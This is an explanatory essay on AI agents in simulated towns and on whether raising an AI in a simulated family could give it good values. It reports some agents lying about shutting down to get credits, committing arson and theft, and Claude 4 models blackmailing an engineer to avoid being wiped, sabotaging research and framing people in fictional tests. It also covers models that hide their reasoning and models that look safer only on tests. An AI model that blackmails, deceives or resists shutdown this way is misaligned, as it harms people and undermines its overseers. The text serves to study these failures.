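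The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed lies. Typically, an agent told one neighbour after another that it had no credits left and was about to shut down, while the town's ledger showed that it still had some. The Grok town's total is lower partly because its agents had only a few days to lie. A language model flagged suspicious statements, and the researchers then checked them against the records. In the mixed town, they confirmed only 12 of the 28 flagged statements as lies. Some of the others were true reports of theft or arson, and some were claims that nobody could check. Judges that only read conversations, like those used to train models in SOTOPIA, cannot check statements against such records.

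### Why did some agents turn to crime?

*Live Science* covered the study in September 2026 under the headline *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*. It reported that the researchers said the models were inclined to commit crimes because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. Time can't be the whole explanation, because agents in the Grok town threw the first punches within hours of the start. One agent hit another and told him to "pay for that", and the other hit back at once.

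The instructions offer a simpler explanation. Every agent had to keep up a level of "influence", and its prompt listed punching and intimidating people among the ways to do so, next to hugging and kissing them. A warning that physical violence is criminal came right after. The conflict mediator's job was to "manufacture productive conflict", and physical confrontations were one of the suggested methods. The description of the arson tool called it an extreme crime, to use only if "your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". A model could easily read this as an invitation to play a villain. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) rebuilt the town with Grok agents. In two of its studies, the agent with the conflict mediator's profile committed 86% to 90% of the crimes, though the totals varied widely between runs.

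Emergence AI points out that the town as a whole had no goal, but each agent had a goal for its role and also had to support itself. The agents therefore weren't really without a task, and it is hard to say what they would have done without a goal or the need to support themselves.

Still, all the towns had the same prompts, and the Claude agents didn't punch anyone. The models must have differed in how they responded to the invitation. The size of these differences is uncertain. The published figures come from one run per town, although Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and report that the overall pattern was consistent. They used cheaper models, not each company's best, and warn against treating the results as a ranking. Some of the numbers also conflict. The paper reports 237 crimes in the mixed town, while the company's page reports 352. The paper also lists 28 cases of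 arson for an agent called Flora, but elsewhere says Flora set 56 fires.

An agent called Kade, running on Claude, committed no crimes in 1,826 actions in the all-Claude town. In the mixed town, Flora, an agent running on Gemini, burned down Kade's home and the library twice each. Kade then threatened Flora once and stole from her twice. Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift, meaning that an agent's behaviour shifts towards the norms of those around it. Emergence AI makes the stronger claim that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers.

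Three acts in 4,122 are weak evidence of a change in norms, especially as all three targeted the agent that had burned down Kade's house, so retaliation is enough to explain them. The drop among Grok agents is more striking, from crimes in 4.6% of their actions in their own town to 0.4% in the mixed one. But the models also played different roles in the two towns, with a Grok agent as conflict mediator in the Grok town and a Gemini agent in the mixed one. Roles don't explain the whole drop, since a Grok agent in Kade's role had a crime rate of 3.6% in the Grok town, but they make it harder to tell how much being with other models affected the Grok agents' behavior.

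Some of the agents' behavior in the towns was gentler. A Claude agent in the mixed town laid 47 bricks for a monument to residents who had died. Its role was to preserve the town's history and create rituals, so this behavior, too, was partly assigned. Agents in the Gemini town declared relationships for 43 of the 90 possible pairings, more than in any other town. They also kept burning things down, so having many relationships evidently did not mean that the agents got along well.

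No model's weights changed in any of the towns, and Akkil and colleagues didn't compare experienced residents with newcomers as the island study did. The results therefore show how agents behaved together, but not whether two weeks together made them better at living with others. One could test this by giving a new arrival a resident's diary and memories and measuring how long the newcomer took to make a friend or settle a quarrel.

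### Gwern's catbot

The writer Gwern Branwen doubts that AIs need this kind of experience at all. In *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, he argues that play solves a problem for animals that machines don't have. A kitten pounces on imaginary prey because it has to learn to hunt before it depends on hunting for food. Each generation has to learn almost from scratch, because nobody can copy an adult cat's brain into a kitten and the genome has no room for everything the adult knows.

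A robot cat could start with the weights of one that is already fully trained. It would then only need to adjust to its own legs, which Gwern thinks would take seconds or minutes. Engineers already train robots in simulations whose physics varies from one episode to the next. The network has to adapt quickly to each change, so a real body is just one more variation. If that failed, the robot cats could pool their recorded experience and train on all of it, whereas people can share only what they can put into words.

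Gwern makes the same argument about curiosity, which he says is useful only if the world contains surprises that an agent can learn from, and if the agent can use what it learns, remember it, and live long enough for the benefits to outweigh the effort of exploring. If any of these conditions is missing, a learning system has no reason to become curious. Where exploration is useful, he expects training on ordinary rewards to produce it without a special drive.

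A large population can explore without any curious members. Suppose a company sells a hundred robots to families that all have the same model of robot nanny, and thinks the nanny is equally likely to respond to 90% or 10% of pointing. It gives each robot one of these two beliefs at random, and the robot acts on it without question. About fifty robots get the 90% belief and point. If the nanny does respond 90% of the time, about 45 of them get what they want, and by evening the company can update all hundred robots. This method is called posterior sampling. Gwern compares its agents to closed-minded fanatics, and everybody else learns from their successes and failures.

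Cloos and colleagues see more promise in play. They suggest that developers could give an agent a rich, safe world to play in before it starts work, much as people have a childhood before they have a job. Developers would then design playgrounds in place of some tasks, and they could also train models to be more playful. An agent would have to know when to stop playing, for example when driving a car on a public road. Their best evidence for play is the jumping throw, which nobody could have set as an exercise because nobody knew it existed.

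Gwern's argument is largely compatible with this discovery, but it suggests that fewer agents need to make it. Once one agent has found the jumping throw, a programmer can copy its note to all the others. On an island that never changes, a few agents could therefore play while the rest read their notes. Cloos and colleagues suggest letting agents share their discoveries, partly to catch mistakes. The agent that thought climbing was a dead end could then have read how twelve others did it.

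Earlier experiments support both sides. Tinker and colleagues' robots nearly made up for a lack of curiosity with longer training, as one would expect if computing power can substitute for it. POET is harder to reconcile with Gwern's view, because walkers trained directly on its hard landscapes failed to cross them, while walkers that had first trained on other landscapes succeeded. Copying weights passes on a skill only after some agent has learned it, and training directly on the target task doesn't always teach it.

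Gwern's case is strongest when agents all face much the same world and the designer can measure success. A thousand warehouse robots, for example, don't each need a period of play. Play is more useful in an unexplored world, or when the agent's later tasks are unknown, because a designer can't write exercises for skills that nobody has thought of.

Other people don't fit neatly into either description. A robot could inherit a general ability to notice when a playmate has had enough, learned by earlier robots with thousands of partners, but it couldn't inherit a history with this particular brother. Unless he is simulated and can be reset too, a hundred copies of the robot can't each meet him for the first time and pool what they learn, because he remembers the first meeting and behaves differently at the second.

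## Would raising an AI in a simulated family give it good values?

A simulated family could probably give an AI good values only if the AI already responded to affection and approval roughly as a child does, perhaps because of built-in social drives or habits learned from human writing. The values would also have to last after the AI left the simulation and met situations that its family never showed it. Writers on AI safety have argued about this proposal for nearly twenty years, mostly by considering hypothetical machines, and experiments on language models now provide some evidence.

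### The case for a good upbringing

In *Safe Baby AGI*, Bieger, Thórisson and Wang (2015) argue for using education to make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safer. An AGI is a machine that can handle a wide range of tasks, including ones its designers didn't foresee. It has to learn from experience, so nobody can predict its long-term behaviour from its source code, and Bieger and colleagues conclude that no mathematical proof can guarantee its safety. But it would start out as ignorant as a baby, and its makers could use this harmless stage to teach it peaceful ways of reaching its goals and the value of relationships. They could also halt its development if they became uncomfortable. Bieger and colleagues add that an AI is unlikely to consider using skills it has never practised.

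In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik also suggests learning from parents, babysitters and preschool teachers how to give a robot the goals people want it to have. *Raising AI by Lowering Expectations*, a review of De Kai's book *Raising AI*, agrees with the book that AI should be seen as a child to raise, but disagrees about who the parents are.

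Bieger and colleagues are right that experience will shape any machine that learns, but a given experience may not shape a machine as it would shape a child. Language models also don't have a harmless infancy, since they train on text about war, fraud and blackmail before anyone starts teaching them to behave well.

### The lever and the machinery

In *Detached Lever Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, thinks people are mistaken when they propose to raise an AI in a kind family, because kindness works on children only through machinery that natural selection built. He compares the proposal to the plot of an old television show, in which the heroes capture an alien ship that can dematerialise, pry a lever off its bridge and take it home, and then their own ship can dematerialise too. People overlook the machinery in children because all children have it, whereas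 some homes are visibly kinder than others.

He also borrows an argument from evolutionary biology. An animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs more genetic machinery than one that always has a thick coat, because it also has to sense the cold and grow the coat in response. Similarly, an AI that becomes kind only if its parents are kind needs a more complicated design than one that is kind regardless. A programmer who can't build the simpler AI therefore shouldn't expect to get the more complicated one just by giving an AI kind parents, and an AI that wants only to make paperclips will still want that however kindly it is raised.

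Byrnes, who imagined a chess player learning only chess in a loving home, also gives real examples. People occasionally raise a wolf or a chimpanzee from birth with love and firm boundaries, and in these stories someone often loses a limb. These are anecdotes, but they are more informative than the example of a rock in a loving home, because wolves and chimpanzees are intelligent and learn from the people around them.

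Yudkowsky is less convincing about how the machinery would have to get into an AI. He asks whether programmers will really write, line by line, the code that makes an ill-treated AI hate them and plot a rebellion. Nobody wrote code like that for language models, yet *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that models from across the industry sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional tests, for example to stop an engineer from shutting them down. Training data can evidently produce a complicated conditional response that no programmer designed.

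### Instincts first, then a family

Byrnes writes his own proposal as a sum:

suitable social instincts + suitable life experience = an AI with good values

He calls such a machine a social-instinct AGI. Its designers would give it an edited set of human social drives, such as sympathy and the wish for approval. They wouldn't choose its goals directly, as they would if they built an AI to design a better solar cell. To trust its goals, they would have to understand how its instincts and experience had produced them.

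In 2017, David Jilk and colleagues defended raising an AI in a family, but only if it already had social drives copied from people. They were discussing machines that imitate the brain's essential computations, and they thought these drives might be necessary for intelligence as well as friendliness. Byrnes agrees that a loving human family would probably work for an AI with such drives, but he doubts that raising it this way is necessary or practical.

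One of Jilk's co-authors no longer considers the approach adequate. Human social instincts are hard to copy, and people who have them still take part in slavery and genocide when it serves their interests or their peers pressure them to. An AI would also lack the social setting that restrains most people's behaviour.

Byrnes raises the related concern that studying people may not be enough to predict an AI's behaviour. The AI probably won't grow up with a human body in a human community, and it might have ten times as many simulated neurons as a brain could hold. He thinks researchers may realistically come to understand a fifth of the brain's social circuitry, which he hopes would explain four fifths of social behaviour. To show that the AI was safe, they would also need a theory of how instincts and experience combine to form a person's morals, which nobody has written.

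One of Byrnes's readers suggested that children might absorb kindness from their culture without any reward, as they absorb the assumptions built into their language. Byrnes replied that in every culture, it has occurred to people to be mean or dishonest. People choose whether to be kind each time they deal with somebody, and their choice depends on what they want. This is a good answer for people, but language models are closer to the reader's description of children, since they pick up habits from text without any reward.

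### After the agent leaves home

Byrnes expects brain-like AI to keep learning for as long as it runs, so its training will include the real world, which its designers can't control. Parents often shape a child's behaviour while she lives with them, but after some years in a distant city she may find that other habits suit her better. In a passage added in January 2026, Byrnes therefore recommends mostly ignoring an AI's childhood as a first approximation. He expects its long-run behaviour to depend on its innate drives and on what works in the world.

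Suppose each year of experience after leaving home replaces 10% of the family's remaining influence. About 35% would be left after ten years, and about 4% after thirty. An AI running 1,000 times as fast as a person would go through those thirty years in eleven days.

Byrnes also gives reasons why childhood might matter. An AI may do something irreversible early on, while its family's influence is still strong. It may also be able to edit its own code more easily than people can change their brains, and so make its childhood desires permanent. In the example, an AI that froze its values after a year would permanently keep 90% of its family's influence.

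Freezing an AI's values helps only if those values are already good. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes considers freezing an AI's desires after it has learned to win approval honestly but before it has learned to win approval by deception. He doubts that an AI would learn the two in that order.

The balance of power may also change when the AI leaves its simulated family. A young agent has parents who might catch it lying, but a superintelligent one might be able to lie without ever being caught. Byrnes gives arguments both for and against expecting such an AI to be honest. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feels ashamed, so an AI that could never be caught might have no reason to be honest. But he worries about being caught even when the other person wouldn't mind the lie, and he doesn't mind annoying people by disagreeing with them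 when he is sure he is right. This suggests that he takes pride in being honest, and such pride can motivate honesty even when nobody is watching.

Byrnes concludes that pride of this kind could survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the AI acquires it in the right way. A child who admires her parents may take pride in whatever they value. Byrnes prefers to start from something the AI enjoys for its own sake. For example, an AI that disliked being confused and loved understanding things might come to admire people who explain things clearly and truthfully, and then take pride in doing the same. An AI raised in a simulated family would acquire pride mainly in the first way, which he thinks is more likely to teach it to please people.

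### Evidence from twins and orphanages

Byrnes's view of childhood draws on research into heritability, the share of the differences between people that is associated with differences in their genes. Identical twins have nearly all their genes in common, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. A simple method estimates heritability and the effect of a shared home from how closely twins resemble each other:

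heritability = 2 × (r₁ − r₂)

effect of a shared home = 2r₂ − r₁

Here r₁ is the correlation between identical twins and r₂ is the correlation between fraternal twins. If the correlations on a personality test are 0.5 and 0.25, heritability is 0.5 and the effect of a shared home is 0. The other half of the variation comes from experiences the twins didn't share and from errors in measurement. Studies of adult personality often find roughly this pattern, so ordinary differences between families seem to have little lasting effect on personality.

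Upbringing may still affect values. Byrnes points out that people from very different cultures and religions have systematically different ideas about how to live a good life. Twin studies mostly miss this effect because both twins in a pair usually grow up in the same culture. Heritability also doesn't measure the effect of instincts that everybody has. If all children have a drive to play, that drive explains none of the differences between them, and the same would be true of a basic capacity to respond to love.

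Twin studies also include few children who suffered extreme neglect. The Romanian orphanages of the 1980s gave children poor food and very little individual care. A long-running study followed 165 Romanian children whom British families adopted in the early 1990s. Those who had spent less than six months in an institution generally developed much like other adopted children. Those who had spent longer there were more likely to have lasting problems, such as being too friendly with strangers, although about one in five had no serious problems at any stage.

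Both cases fit Byrnes's sum, since the orphans lacked normal care and the wolves and chimpanzees, though cared for, lacked human instincts. The orphans were also poorly fed, which makes it harder to tell how much of the harm came from a lack of affection. Human evidence can't show how much affection a machine would need. It does suggest that avoiding a terrible childhood matters more than perfecting a good one, but this offers AI designers little reassurance, because an AI's childhood could easily fall outside the range of ordinary human families.

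### Twenty years in a week

Raising an AI in a real family would also be slow. A computer chip switches about every 0.5 nanoseconds, while Byrnes estimates that neurons work with a precision of about 5 milliseconds, so the chip is 10 million times as fast. Even if engineers were 10,000 times worse than the brain at doing many calculations at once, a simulated brain would still run 1,000 times as fast as a real one. It would go through 20 years of experience in about 7.3 days.

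Suppose that 3,000 hours of this upbringing consist of conversation with real people, who can't talk any faster. That is less than 2% of twenty years, but it takes 125 days. Training would then last more than four months instead of a week, with conversation taking up about 95% of the time. Ten attempts would take over three and a half years instead of ten weeks. A company that raised its AI in a human family would fall far behind one that decided, rightly or wrongly, that a family was unnecessary.

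Ten copies of the AI could each talk to a different person for 300 hours, and engineers could merge what the copies learned. This would cut the conversation from 125 days to 12.5, and Byrnes thinks it might teach the AI nearly as much. But nobody would have known the AI for more than 300 hours, so it would learn less about long relationships. The speed estimate is very uncertain. If the AI ran only ten times as fast as a person, its twenty years would take two years of training, and 125 days of conversation would make much less difference.

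Byrnes would prefer the AI to learn mostly by watching videos of people, because engineers can speed them up. He cites anthropological evidence that in most cultures adults do little deliberate teaching, and that when they do teach, it is mainly to control children's behaviour. Children learn a great deal by watching and then practising by themselves. Engineers could also choose the AI's role models, as parents of teenagers cannot, by labelling which people in the videos deserve admiration.

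One of Byrnes's readers objected that babies learn much better from interaction than from watching. The chicks that showed no attachment to a companion behind one-way glass give this some support. The reader suggested a simulated family instead, which would respond to the AI and could run as fast as the AI did. It would also let researchers try different innate drives and compare how the agents turned out, which nobody could do with children.

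Byrnes thinks this creates a chicken-and-egg problem. A parent is useful because she responds according to real human values, so anyone who could program such a parent would already have solved most of the problem of giving an AI good values. He also expects that if each generation of AIs raised the next, their values would drift away from human ones. For example, if each generation passed on 95% of what it had learned from the previous one, about 60% of the original would remain after ten generations.

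Language models weaken this objection, because they can already play a patient mother without anyone writing down how she thinks. But a simulated mother can respond only to what the software shows her. Suppose the agent secretly takes its brother's toast and then comforts him when he cries. A mother who sees only their conversation, and no evidence such as crumbs on the agent's plate, will praise the agent for its kindness. She may also fail to teach it that some harm is permanent, because resetting the software undoes anything the agent does to her.

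### Would its kindness extend to real people?

An agent could grow up caring about its simulated brother but not about human beings. Byrnes raised this problem in a discussion with Cannell about social instincts that develop among AIs cooperating in a simulation. Those instincts would probably rely on rough cues for recognising another AI, so the agent might treat people as friends, outsiders or objects, and Byrnes thinks nobody could know in advance which. He notes that human social instincts are similarly inconsistent about animals, since they influence how people treat some animals but not how people run factory farms.

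Cannell expects the instincts to carry over if the simulation contains realistic people. The agent would treat real people differently only if it had a strangely specific way of telling them from simulated ones and was sure that it wasn't in another simulation. He adds that humans readily see minds in animals and even in inanimate objects.

They had different simulations in mind, so both could be right. Cannell's argument depends on simulated people being realistic enough for the agent to recognise real people later. Researchers have trained agents from scratch in worlds with much simpler characters, such as spheres, scripted caregivers and fish. Most of McGraw and colleagues' artificial fish stayed almost entirely with fish of the colour they grew up with, which shows how narrow a learned social preference can be.

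An agent could also care about too many things. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* gives the example of an AI that spends resources that people need on the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes would tune the AI to care specifically about people, and let people decide how it should treat animals.

### Do trained values carry over to new situations?

Pretrained language models don't fit either side's picture of a young AI. No one gave them social instincts, but they can respond to kindness much as people do because they learned from human writing. That writing includes stories about cruel people and treacherous machines, so a model would already be able to act like a villain when it entered a simulated family.

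Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic think this is mostly why the Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail. In one test, the model reads in company emails that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Most of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat, which gave it no practice at taking actions on its own. The researchers suggest that the model treated the emails as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as it had learned AIs act in such stories. In a related test, it misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

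They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 in several ways and measured how often it blackmailed somebody, sabotaged research or framed somebody for a crime. The table gives the average across the three tests.

| Additional training | Tokens of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Resisting temptations similar to the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
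| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advising users about their ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% or less |

In the last kind of training, the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice, so the examples were quite unlike the tests. This model also did best on a broader audit of its behaviour. Training on temptations similar to the tests made the model look safer on those tests but didn't improve its results on separate audits. The quality of the advice mattered too. As a final step in preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to match its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character and values it wants Claude to have. When the researchers skipped this step, the model misbehaved 19% of the time.

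Stories also helped. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and fiction about AIs behaving well, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, including the AI's reasons for what it did and how it coped with criticism, but they weren't about blackmail. This somewhat supports Byrnes's idea that an AI could learn values mostly by observing others, since no parent responded to the model's behavior. But the model had already learned from a vast amount of human writing, so the result may not apply to an agent that starts untrained.

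The improvement lasted through further reinforcement learning. However, that training used tasks meant to make the model harmless, so it also encouraged good behavior. A harder test would reward the model for winning or making money and then check whether it still behaved well. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would prevent reward hacking if later training encouraged it.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't trained for, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic notes that the researchers didn't check whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

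Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) is less encouraging. Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic studies what happens inside models, reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since they tried many sets of examples and found large differences between them. Their first attempt cut misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, which is the kind of result Lindsey describes.

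It may also become harder to tell whether a model has adopted a value or has only learned how to behave in familiar situations. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A developer who reads only what the model writes could therefore miss its reasons for behaving well. Similarly, a simulated mother could praise an agent for comforting the brother whose toast it took.
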